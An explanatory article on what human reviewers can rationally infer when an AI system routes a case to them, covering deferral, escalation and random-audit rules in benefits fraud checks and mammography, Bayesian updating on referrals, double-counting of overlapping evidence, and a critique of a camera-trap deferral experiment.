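# What experts infer when an AI routes a case to them

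## How AI systems send cases to people

Many organisations let an AI system settle some cases and send the rest to a person. A hospital may do this with scans, or a benefits office with claims. The person who receives a case has its file and sometimes also knows that an AI sent it. Researchers in machine learning and the psychology of judgment have begun to study what a careful person should infer from knowing this, and what people actually infer.

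In Britain, people who apply for Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, a machine-learning model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent. If the estimate is high, an employee reviews the evidence and approves or declines the request.

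What a person can infer from a referral (any case that an AI system sends to a person for decision) depends on the routing rule, which fixes what the system settles and what it refers. The person who decides the case is the reviewer. If the employee knew that the model picks out risky requests, the arrival of one of these requests would be some evidence of fraud, even before anyone opened the file. If the department had instead built a system that passes on whatever it cannot classify with confidence, the arrival would be evidence that the request was hard for the system to classify, rather than that it was fraudulent. If a lottery had picked the request, the employee could infer nothing from its arrival.

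### Four routing rules

Most routing rules start from a score between 0 and 1, the AI's estimate of the probability that a case is positive (for example, that a scan shows cancer or a claim is fraudulent). Scores are calibrated if they match how often cases are positive, so that 70% of cases scored 0.7 are positive.

One common rule is deferral, which sends people the cases the AI is uncertain about, meaning those that score near the decision threshold. The designer sets two cut-offs. The system labels cases below the lower one negative and cases above the upper one positive, and a person reviews the rest. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* describes how Vara, a commercial system for reading mammograms, applies this rule with a pair of scores. A clinic can configure it to label, say, 50% of examinations negative and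 the most suspicious 1% positive. The remainder are marked "unclassified" and should be interpreted by radiologists.

A system can also defer when the person is likely to do better than the AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, which decides when an existing diagnostic AI should defer to clinicians. It estimates from past cases how often the AI and the clinicians were each right at a given AI score, and defers where the clinicians were right more often. The AI's uncertainty alone does not trigger a deferral. In a test on tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that deferring based on the score could add very little.

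Escalation is based on risk instead: the system sends on cases that score above a threshold because it rates them as likely positive, and its confidence in that rating may be high. The DWP model escalates cases, as did the AI in ScreenTrustCAD, a mammography study in which two radiologists and an AI each read the scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that an examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference, where radiologists settle doubtful cases, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. In the Swedish MASAI trial, examinations that the AI scored 1 to 9 got one reader and those scored 10 got two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Anyone who knew that rule could infer from a second reading that the score was 10.

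The last rule is random selection. DWP mixes randomly chosen requests in with the high-risk ones, and the referral of one of these control cases is no evidence about its risk. Control cases also supply a baseline, and DWP estimates that the model is around three times as effective as the random sample at identifying fraud risk. That estimate depends on employees' judgment, because DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) treats a referral as correct if the employee went on to refuse payment. Employees who knew which requests the model had flagged might refuse more of them for that reason, and the model would look better even if they had caught no more fraud. DWP does not tell employees which requests the model flagged, and it gives them no risk rating.

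### From the reject option to learning to defer

The older approach is for a system to defer when it is uncertain. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best way for a pattern-recognition system to balance errors against "rejections", cases on which it declines to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) restates the framework that grew out of this work. If every rejection carries a constant penalty *c* and every error a penalty of 1, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. With *c* at 0.1, it answers at 90% confidence or above. The rule doesn't depend on how well the person who receives the rejected cases can handle them.

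In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) account for the person who receives the case, an approach they call learning to defer. They replace Chow's constant penalty for handing over a case with the loss that the downstream decision-maker actually incurs on it. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. Chow's rule would pass these to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the detector's unreliable answer. Chow's framework is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same expected loss on every case.

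What remained was a good way to train such a system. Mozannar and Sontag supplied a training objective whose minimum, over all possible models, coincides with the best rule, and they wrote that rule down:

defer if P(expert is right | case) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right | case)

If the AI is 80% sure of its answer, it defers to an expert who gets such cases right 85% of the time, but not to one who gets them right 75% of the time. The expert may do well because of information the AI doesn't have, such as a conversation with the patient.

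### Prevalence, errors and the reviewer's criterion

Describing how a referral affects a reviewer requires some terms from screening and psychology. The examples here use counts from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 461,818 women in the German screening programme.

Prevalence is the share of positive cases in a given set. In the study, radiologists found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women, but routing splits the cases into groups with different prevalence. Vara, the AI in the study, tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, and these yielded 45 cancers, or 0.17 per 1,000. The rest yielded about 14 per 1,000. A reviewer's prior is the probability she assigns to a case being positive before she examines it. If she knows only that a scan came from screening, a prior near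 0.006 would be sensible, though her actual prior may differ. Learning that an AI referred the scan gives her reason to change her prior, by an amount that depends on the routing rule.

A false positive is a negative case that someone calls positive. The German programme recalled 41.9 women per 1,000 for further tests, and about 36 of those proved not to have cancer. A false negative is a positive case that someone calls negative. False negatives are harder to count, because a missed tumour surfaces later or elsewhere. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the same programme for 2011 to 2016, when screening caught around 70% of cancers and missed about 30%.

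Two quite different things can change a reviewer's errors. Imagine an employee who sees 100 fraudulent requests and 100 honest ones, and declines 84 of the fraudulent and 16 of the honest. One day she starts to demand stronger evidence before declining, and the counts fall to 69 and 7. Her criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before calling a case positive, has moved. She is no better or worse at telling fraud from honesty. A colleague who declines 93 of the fraudulent and 7 of the honest has better discrimination, and no shift in the first employee's criterion would get her there. (The numbers follow the standard textbook model, in which the evidence for each kind of case forms a bell curve. The curves lie two standard deviations apart for her and three for the colleague.)

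The distinction matters because a message saying only that an AI sent the case adds no information about what is in the file. The message can easily shift the reviewer's criterion, but it improves discrimination only if it gets the reviewer to look harder or differently. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which of the two has changed. If only 1% of requests were fraudulent, the employee's stricter criterion would raise her accuracy from 84% to about 93%, but the share of frauds she let through would nearly double, from 16% to 31%.

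### What the reviewer sees

A designer can choose whether to tell people that the AI referred a case to them, and whether to show them the AI's assessment of it, either as the score itself or as the prediction it implies. When the referral is a deferral, the message telling people about it is called the deferral status. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) separated the two choices in an experiment where the task was to say whether an animal was present in wildlife camera photographs. Combining the two choices gives four designs.

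| Referral | Prediction or score | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | The case alone |
| Shown | Hidden | "AI model deferred" |
| Hidden | Shown | "AI model predicts no animal present" |
| Shown | Shown | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" |

DWP's employees work under the first design. The second is typical of selective prediction, in which the AI withholds its prediction on cases where it is likely to be wrong and leaves them to a person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used it with hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. When a prediction was hidden, the clinicians read "the model defers to you" instead.

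An interface can show the system's score without showing that the system deferred, or the reverse, but a reviewer may still be able to infer one from the other. If she knows that the system defers only when the score is between 0.3 and 0.7, she can estimate the score from the deferral status alone, or infer from a displayed score of 0.5 that the system deferred. Hiding the referral also achieves little if she knows that her queue contains only referrals, so control cases are also useful for preventing that inference.

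### The fixed-reviewer assumption

Most of the technical work assumes that none of this disclosure matters. It makes the fixed-reviewer assumption, which is that people decide referred cases exactly as they would with no AI in the workflow. Papers often build this assumption into their definition of the expert. Madras and colleagues model the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines an expert as "a fixed predictor". In the equations of Mozannar and Sontag, the expert may err at random, but the chance of each answer depends only on the case and the correct answer, not on whether the system deferred.

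From the assumption follows the usual way of estimating how well a human–AI team will do:

system accuracy = (share automated × AI accuracy on automated cases) + (share referred × unaided human accuracy on referred cases)

Suppose an AI decides 800 of 1,000 cases with 97% accuracy and refers the other 200 to people, who would get 85% of them right working without AI. Combining these figures gives 776 + 170 correct decisions, or 94.6% accuracy for the team. If the AI would have got 82% of the referred cases right, using it alone would give 94.0%. The benefit of involving people is the share of cases referred times the gap between human and AI accuracy on those cases, here 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 percentage points. If knowing that a case was referred lowers the reviewers' accuracy by three points, the benefit disappears, and if it lowers their accuracy by five, the team does worse than the AI alone.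 It could equally raise their accuracy by five points, in which case the simulation underestimates the team's performance.

The formula is attractive because researchers can use it without recruiting reviewers. It needs three entries per case: the AI's score, a decision a person has already made, and the correct answer. With these, a researcher can test thousands of cut-offs in an afternoon. Dvijotham and colleagues evaluated CoDoC this way on mammograms from 25,856 British women screened at two centres between 2012 and 2015. They calculated that it would produce 25% fewer false positives than the standard two-reader process and reduce clinicians' work by 66%, while detecting cancer at the same rate. Their calculation assumes that clinicians and the AI interpret cases independently, and they write that measuring the gains from actual interaction would require prospective studies with readers.

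Sending cases to people can also fail for reasons unrelated to what reviewers believe about the AI, such as fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly called healthy) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The system proposed in the paper tracks the expert's recent record and adjusts which cases it defers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models how performance changes as the workload builds up.

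Routing also changes the mix of cases that people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three kinds of deferral system on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training set. When the systems deferred about a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort galaxy images that an AI had deferred, and varied the mix of galaxy types between groups. People classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time when half of the images were smooth, and 62% when nine in ten were. The smooth images came from the same pool in both groups, so composition alone changed accuracy by ten points. That is more than many of the gains that simulations report, although the participants were online volunteers whose only training in the task was a few examples.

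This worry applies to a simulation in the German mammography study. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the results if the AI alone had decided every examination it tagged as normal, which was 56.7% of the total. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the group without AI support, and recalls were 15.0% lower. But the radiologists whose decisions went into that estimate had also been reading the examinations tagged as normal. Without those, the proportion of cancers among the examinations they read would more than double, and no one has observed how they would read under those conditions.

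Reviewers may also infer something from the way a case reaches them. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a workflow with no AI differs from one in which the AI has told the clinician that it is withholding its output. The German reading times fit the idea that people treat a case according to its label. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 on those with no tag and 99 on those the AI rated highly suspicious. These times do not prove the idea, since normal scans may be quicker to read and suspicious ones could trigger an alert that asked the radiologist to look again. A simulation that uses historical decisions cannot test it either. The radiologists who read the British mammograms could infer nothing from a scan's arrival, because CoDoC had not sent it.

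## What a referral tells a rational reviewer

A reviewer who knows the routing rule can work out a prior before she opens the file. If the AI's scores are calibrated, her prior should be the average score of the cases that the rule sends to people:

P(positive | referred) = average score among the referred cases

This follows from calibration, which implies that the share of positives in a queue of any size will equal the average score of its cases, apart from chance variation. The rule must pick cases by score alone, or by score and random selection. If it also uses other information, such as which clinic a scan came from, the scores must also be calibrated within the referred group.

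Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, use this average to work out which cases a designer should automate. In their fact-checking task, 65.4% of statements were true. Under one of their rules, the AI settled every statement it scored below 0.40 or above 0.67, and 57% of the statements left for people were true. Anyone who knew that rule but saw no scores should have started from a 57% chance that a referred statement was true.

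### One file, four conclusions

Suppose an AI scores 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive, and sorts them into three bands. The low band has 9,000 cases and 9 positives, the middle band 900 cases and 36 positives, and the high band 100 cases and 55 positives. A system that defers when it is uncertain would send reviewers the middle band, while one that escalates risky cases would send the high band, or perhaps both the middle and high bands.

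A reviewer opens a referred file and finds something suspicious. How far it should move her depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the case is positive than if it is negative. Let the ratio be 10. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a case is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

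odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The middle band has 36 positives and 864 negatives, so the prior odds of a positive are 1 to 24. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 24, a probability of about 29%. The table gives the results for this rule and three others.

| What the rule refers | Cases | Positives | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle band | 900 | 36 | 4% | 29% |
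| High band | 100 | 55 | 55% | 92% |
| Middle and high bands | 1,000 | 91 | 9.1% | 50% |
| Random sample | 100 | 1 | 1% | 9% |

The same file supports four conclusions, and a reviewer who reached any one of them could be reasoning correctly.

The referral is itself evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. The high band holds 55% of all positives but only 0.45% of all negatives (45 of 9,900), so a referral from that band has a ratio of about 121. This is much stronger evidence than anything the reviewer found in the file. A referral from the middle band has a ratio of about 4, and one by lottery has a ratio of 1, which leaves the prior at 1%.

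Hospitals already use bands of roughly this shape. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed up 24,427 screening mammograms that Transpara, a commercial system, had rated low, intermediate or elevated in risk. Among women with no history of breast surgery and no biopsy clips (small markers left in the breast after a biopsy), who made up most of the sample, radiologists found cancer in 0.6 per 1,000 low-risk examinations, 10.4 per 1,000 intermediate ones and 136 per 1,000 elevated ones. They found cancer in 2.2% of the intermediate and elevated examinations combined. A radiologist who knew only that a scan had scored above "low" should therefore have had a prior probability of cancer about one-sixth that of a radiologist who knew it had scored "elevated".

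Whether such differences change a decision depends on how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. If they are equally bad, the reviewer should call a case positive when it is more than 50% likely to be positive. In the example, her finding would then justify a positive call for the high band, but not for the middle band or the random sample. If a false negative is five times as bad as a false positive, the threshold drops to one in six, and the middle-band case, at 29%, should also be called positive.

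The same logic determines whether it is worth asking a person at all. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that a reviewer's knowledge has value for a decision only if it could move the probability across the threshold at which the best action changes. They tested this on chest X-rays read by a model and five radiologists, using the tenth of cases on which reader and model disagreed most. The same radiologist readings left the best action unchanged in 11% of these cases when the threshold was one half, but in 97% when it was five in six, the threshold that applies if false alarms are five times as bad as misses.

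### When the reviewer does not know the rule

A reviewer may know that an AI sent her the case but not why. Suppose she knows only that half of all referrals come from the high band and half from a lottery. In every 200 referrals, the 100 high-band cases include 55 positives and the 100 lottery cases include about 1. Her prior is 56 in 200, or 28%, and the same evidence raises it to about 80%.

The 80% comes from weighting the answers under the two rules, 92% and 9%, by how likely each rule is to have sent her the case, given the suspicious finding. Such findings are far more common in the high band, where most cases are positive, than in a random sample, so making one raises the chance that the case came from the high band from 50% to about 85%. A simple average of the two answers, 51%, is wrong because it ignores what the finding reveals about how the case reached her.

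If she doesn't know the mix either, she is in the position of a prisoner in an old puzzle that Grünwald and Halpern use as an example in *Updating Probabilities*. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. Prisoner a's chance of execution now depends on how the jailer chooses when both b and c are to die. If he tosses a coin, it is still two-thirds. If he always names b when he can, it is one-half, which is also the intuitive answer, since either a or c must be the one who is spared. If he names b only when he has no choice, a is certain to die.

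Grünwald and Halpern use the term "protocol" for how the jailer chooses his answer, and they trace the mistake to leaving the protocol out of the calculation. A routing rule is a protocol in this sense. Grünwald and Halpern say a person can safely leave the protocol out when the message is equally probable in every situation compatible with it. A referral is compatible with both a positive and a negative case, so the reviewer can ignore the routing rule only if it refers positives and negatives at the same rate, as a lottery does.

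*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for people who cannot find out the protocol, but no update rule can recover the missing information. In the 10,000-case example, a reviewer who doesn't know which band her case came from has to allow for the low band, where only 1 in 1,000 cases is positive, because the system might be auditing its own negatives. After her finding, the probability that the case is positive could be anywhere from 1% to 92%. To narrow that range, she must learn the referral rule or track how her referrals turn out.

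### Difficulty and suspicion

A referral can also be a sign that a case is difficult. Difficulty should affect how much effort the reviewer spends and how far she trusts her own reading, whereas suspicion should affect her prior.

A less trustworthy reading has a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Suppose a finding usually has a ratio of 10, but only 3 on blurred scans. In a middle-band case, it would raise the probability from 4% to 11% on a blurred scan, compared with 29% on a clear one. In a high-band case, it would raise the probability to 79% instead of 92%. Difficulty therefore keeps the conclusion closer to the prior, whatever the prior is, while suspicion changes the prior.

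A referral can be evidence that a case is difficult without being evidence of fraud, or the reverse. A benefits office's system might refer every claim with documents too faint for it to read. If faint documents are as common among honest claimants as among fraudulent ones, the employee who reviews these claims should expect slow work but keep the same estimate of the probability of fraud. If the system instead referred every claim made in the name of someone on the register of deaths, nearly all of them would be fraudulent, and she could confirm each one in a minute.

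Deferral rules based on the AI's uncertainty usually convey some of both. The middle band holds the cases the AI was unsure about, yet its prior of 4% is four times the base rate. When positives are rare, a case the AI cannot rule out is more likely than average to be positive. The reverse holds when positives are common. In the fact-checking task, the statements the AI was unsure about were less likely to be true than statements in general.

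Difficulty also depends on who is looking. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) collects questions that people find straightforward and leading AI models often get wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. If an AI deferred on that question, a reviewer who took the deferral as a warning might waste time looking for a trick and end up doubting a correct first answer.

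Medicine has similar cases. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, seven cancers fell in the half of examinations with the lowest AI risk scores, and a panel of radiologists judged six of them clearly visible. A system that cleared the low-scoring half on its own would not have sent these scans to a reviewer, so a reviewer cannot assume that her queue contains all the cases on which the AI does badly.

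Learning to defer gives the reviewer even less information about difficulty, because its rule compares her chance of being right with the AI's. The system might defer a case when her chance is 99% and the AI's is 98%, or when the figures are 55% and 50%. The reviewer can infer that the designers expect her to do at least as well as the AI, but not whether the case is hard or easy.

A hard case doesn't always warrant more time, either. Extra effort is worthwhile when it could produce evidence strong enough to change the decision. With a threshold of 50%, a high-band case starts at 55%, and fairly weak evidence of innocence would change the decision. A random case starts at 1% and would need evidence of guilt with a likelihood ratio above 99. If a scan is too blurred to read, looking at it for another five minutes won't produce either kind of evidence, and the reviewer would do better to order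 a new one.

### The argument for adjusting

The argument that reviewers should adjust their prior to the referral has three premises:

1. The reviewer knows the routing rule.
2. The scores are calibrated.
3. Her evidence is independent of the AI's. Among positive cases, the AI's score gives no clue to what she will find in the file, and the same is true among negative cases.

If all three hold, the reviewer should start from the average score of the referred cases, convert it to odds, and multiply by the likelihood ratio of what she finds. A reviewer who doesn't adjust for the referral treats a high-band case as if it had been picked at random. She would put the probability at 9%, when 92% of the high-band cases with that evidence are positive.

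Adjusting can be worthwhile even when the rule is crude. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky consider a system that accepts as true every statement scored above 0.58 and leaves the rest to people, without showing them the scores. People who knew only that 65% of all statements were true classified 61.2% of the remaining statements correctly. The economists predict that people would classify 65.3% correctly if they knew what share of the remaining statements was true.

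A reviewer who only partly knows the rule can still adjust if she has a fair idea of the mix, as the 28% prior showed. Calibration is harder for her to check, because scores can be calibrated overall and still mislead for a particular group. Ambinder and colleagues found cancer in 13.6% of the examinations rated elevated among women without breast surgery or biopsy clips, compared with 5.5% among women who had had breast surgery and 4.9% among those with biopsy clips. Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, at roughly 8 per 1,000. The difference came mainly from false alarms. The system rated 2.7% of cancer-free examinations as elevated in the first group and about 6% in the other two.

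Suppose a radiologist finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 on an elevated scan from a woman with a clip. Her estimate of the chance of cancer would rise to 61% if she started from 13.6%, but only to 34% if she started from 4.9%. The lower percentages are rough because they rest on only 17 cancers across the two groups. A radiologist who knows about the false alarms can also correct for them case by case, because a clip or surgical scar often shows on the image. Starting from the manufacturer's expected rate for elevated examinations, 167 cancers per 1,000, would mislead her further.

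### Counting the same evidence twice

Independence is the premise most likely to fail. Madras and colleagues assumed in their model of deferral that the person has information the AI lacks. But in many jobs, the person and the AI look at much the same material.

Take the extreme case, in which the reviewer sees only what the AI saw and the AI has already made full use of it. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 60% of positive scans and 6% of negative ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 10. The AI has picked up the shadow too, and that is partly why some scans scored high. If all 100 scans in the high band have the shadow, finding it on one of them tells the reviewer nothing new. Of those 100 scans 55 are positive, so the answer stays at 55%. A reviewer who multiplies the odds by 10 and arrives at 92% has counted the shadow twice, once in the score and once in her own reading. (If scores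 vary within the band, careful reading may help her judge whether this case belongs near the top or the bottom of it, but it cannot take her beyond the highest score in the band.)

Partial overlap gives an answer in between. Suppose the shadow appears on 50 of the 55 positives in the high band and on 20 of the 45 negatives. Then 50 of the 70 scans with a shadow are positive, or 71%. The likelihood ratio within the band is about 2, although it is 10 across all cases. The formula that works in every case, with or without independence, uses the ratio among referred cases:

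odds after the evidence = odds among referred cases × P(evidence | positive, referred) / P(evidence | negative, referred)

Few reviewers will know that last ratio, because people usually learn what a finding is worth from the general run of cases.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how much the value of a second opinion can depend on whether it is independent of the first. In their example, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A single flag from either raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI has only re-read the X-ray that the doctor already read, its flag adds almost nothing, and the chance stays close to 6.5%.

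The overlap coefficient measures this problem as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten cues and the doctor already knows eight of them, the overlap is 0.8. Extra information can never leave an ideal reasoner worse off, since she can ignore it. But Amin and colleagues prove that someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent may, with enough overlap, decide worse with a sound but weak AI than with none.

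The overlap varies by task. In the fact-checking experiment, people could search the web and the AI could not. The correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so multiplying the odds there would be only a small error.

Radiology is a less favourable setting. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays, in some conditions with an AI's predictions from the same images. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, and so double-counted the information the two shared. They also gave the AI too little weight in that model.

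The patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, improved the radiologists' diagnoses. A cloudy area on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, and without one, cancer becomes more likely. A radiologist who receives an escalated scan can give this history full or nearly full weight, but should give less to the cloudy area, which the AI also detected.

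Even two very different tests can be wrong about the same case. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen in people who have recovered from tuberculosis. Old lung damage can make their chest X-rays look positive, and leftover bacterial DNA in their sputum can also produce a positive result on the molecular test meant to confirm the X-ray. A reviewer who runs a new test on an escalated case therefore has to ask whether the new test could be wrong for the same reason as the AI.

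Dependence can also make a test more useful. Among people with tuberculosis in population surveys, 42% reported symptoms and 41% had bacteria visible in a sputum smear. If the two were independent, 17% would have had both, but Kendall and colleagues report 22%. So the smear test detects about 52% of tuberculosis cases sent for testing because of symptoms, compared with 41% of all cases.

Medical researchers call this kind of variation the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, note that a test developed in a high-risk population typically flags a smaller share of both positives and negatives in a low-risk one. The likelihood ratio can stay the same. A test that flags 60% of positives and 6% of negatives in one group, and 80% and 8% in another, has a ratio of 10 in both. Elie and Coste (2008),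 in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the term "spectrum bias" for variation that does change the ratio, which is the kind that would mislead a reviewer.

Overlap also means that the average score no longer captures everything relevant about a queue. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compare two situations in which the average is 0.5. In one, every case scores 0.5. In the other, half the cases score 0 and half score 1, and the reviewer doesn't know which are which. Her prior is 50% in both situations, but if her own reading always matches the AI's, she will be right half the time in the first and every time in the second.

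A reviewer's adjustment can also lead someone else to count evidence twice. Suppose her verdict goes to a conference that also sees the AI's score. If she has raised her estimate because the AI escalated the case, the conference will count the score once through her estimate and once directly. She should instead report how strongly the file alone points to a positive case and let the conference add the score.

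## When reviewers take a deferral to mean the case is hard

A reviewer who learns that an AI has deferred a case to her may conclude that the case is hard and look at it more carefully. If so, designers could improve decisions just by telling people that the AI deferred. Bondi and colleagues made the first direct test of this idea, using wildlife photographs from the Serengeti, and found that people who were told about the deferral did better. They suggest that people concentrated harder, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

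### The camera-trap experiment

The photographs came from camera traps, which take a picture when something nearby moves. Wind and heat also set them off, and about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. The AI was meant to filter out the empty pictures, and it deferred those that scored between two cut-offs. The researchers chose the cut-offs by running simulations on pictures that volunteers had already labelled, looking for the pair that gave the highest accuracy for a given amount of human work.

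They chose a band that deferred 1% of pictures. A wider band would have been more accurate by this calculation, but the narrow one cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to about three. In a test set of roughly 150,000 pictures, 1,297 fell inside the band. The AI was right on 57.7% of these and on 97.8% of the rest, so the deferred pictures were in fact harder for the AI.

The researchers picked 80 deferred pictures for the experiment and recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. The participants read about camera traps and the AI, practised on ten pictures with the AI's help, and then rated each of the 80 on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". They saw each of the four combinations of deferral status and prediction with 20 pictures. The researchers did not tell them that the AI had deferred all 80.

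They were right on 61.9% of the pictures shown with the deferral status alone, and on 58.4% of those shown with no message. Counting pictures with and without a prediction together, they scored 60.4% when they saw the deferral status and 57.4% when they didn't. Showing a prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. These averages imply that they scored about 59% with both messages and about 57% with the prediction alone, the lowest of the four designs.

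Guessing would have scored 50%, so nobody found the task easy. With about 1,000 deferred pictures a month, the gain of 3.5 percentage points from the deferral status would mean only 35 more correct answers. But adding a line of text takes almost no effort, and if the gain is real, the fixed-reviewer assumption fails even on a task as simple as looking for an animal.

### Why the predictions did harm

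Participants used the AI's predictions. Bondi and colleagues compared people's answers to the same picture with no message and with the prediction alone. Agreement with the AI was 8 percentage points higher when people saw its prediction. The difference was 11.6 points when they were unsure of their own answers and 4.5 points when they were confident.

Seeing the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute the difference to people and the AI tending to err on the same pictures. A correct prediction can help only people who would otherwise have answered wrongly, and most people were already right on the pictures the AI got right. On the pictures it got wrong, about half of the participants' answers were right without the prediction, and seeing it could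 lead people to change them.

The published averages allow a rough check. On pictures the AI classified correctly, about 34% of people's answers were wrong with no message, and seeing the AI's prediction cut that by 5.1 points, or 15% of the wrong answers. On pictures the AI got wrong, about 51% of answers were right with no message, and seeing the prediction cut that by 8.7 points, or 17% of the right answers. So people followed right and wrong predictions about equally readily. The wrong predictions had a larger effect because there were more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct.

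The choice of pictures also worked against the predictions. The researchers selected the 80 pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect "animal" and "no animal" predictions. The chance that a picture contained an animal was therefore 50% whichever prediction the AI made. People who can do better than chance will on average lose accuracy by following such predictions, so the experiment gave them almost no chance to help. The practice round made this worse, because the AI was right on nine of the ten practice pictures and participants had reason to expect much more accurate predictions than they got.

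Predictions would have done less harm in a real queue, where the AI was right on 57.7% of the deferred pictures. If right and wrong predictions had each affected people as much as they did in the experiment, the loss from showing the prediction alone would have been about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. There would have been no loss if the AI had been right on 63% of the pictures it deferred.

The deferral status also changed how people used a prediction. People fell below chance on the AI's errors when they saw only its prediction of no animal, but not when they were also told that it had deferred. They seem to have taken the deferral as a warning to discount the prediction. This is sensible, but it has little to do with concentrating on the picture, and it accounts for part of the three-point average benefit of the deferral status. Only the comparison without predictions, 61.9% against 58.4%,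 can show whether a deferral on its own improves people's accuracy.

### Did people look harder?

Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants may have inferred that the deferred pictures were difficult and therefore concentrated harder. They report no data on how long people spent on each picture, and recommend that later studies collect timings to find out why the deferral status helped.

Extra effort should improve discrimination, but the scores could also have risen because participants changed their criterion for reporting an animal. When volunteers labelled the Serengeti pictures, their errors were mostly missed animals, which suggests that people demand a lot of evidence before they report one. A participant who reads that the AI deferred can infer that it did not simply label the picture empty, and this is a reason to report an animal on weaker evidence. It would have been a good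 reason, because half of the 80 pictures contained an animal, compared with about three in ten of the pictures that camera traps take.

Suppose a participant reports an animal in 29% of the pictures that contain one and in 12% of those that don't. She is right about 58% of the time. If she relaxes her criterion and reports an animal in 62% of the pictures that contain one and 38% of those that don't, she is right about 62% of the time, although her discrimination is unchanged under the bell-curve model. A shift that large seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, but a smaller one could have produced part of it. The paper reports accuracy under each message but not how often people reported an animal, so its results cannot separate the effects of effort and criterion, though the participants' individual ratings could.

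The results for pictures that the AI got wrong also cast some doubt on the idea that people benefited from looking harder. Participants performed at about chance on these pictures whether they saw no message, the deferral status alone or both messages, so if the deferral status did make them look harder, it doesn't seem to have helped much. Some of the animals were distant shapes on the horizon, and looking longer may not reveal any more about them.

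### The contrast between messages

Every participant saw all four messages, mixed across the 80 pictures. Someone who reads "AI model deferred" under one picture and sees nothing under the next may assume the AI was sure about the second picture and take less care with it. The 3.5-point gap would then combine extra care on some pictures with reduced care on others, and nobody can tell from the results how much each contributed.

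The same contrast may have made the predictions more misleading. Without any mention of a deferral, "AI model predicts no animal present" seems to come from a system that was confident enough to answer, but the AI had been unsure about every picture in the set. A reviewer who sees only deferred cases would not meet this contrast, because the same message would appear on every case, and she might soon stop noticing it.

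The way the researchers assigned pictures to messages is another source of doubt. They made four versions of the survey, each with its own random draw, so the pictures shown with the deferral status did not exactly match those shown without it. Some pictures were far harder than others, and the paper's comparison of agreement rates implies a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points between pictures. With differences that large, uneven draws would typically produce gaps of around five points between two messages even if the messages had no effect.

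The statistical test behind the main result allows for differences between participants but not between pictures, so its p-value of less than 0.001 overstates the evidence for the 3.5-point gap. The evidence that people follow predictions is stronger, because that analysis compared answers to the same pictures.

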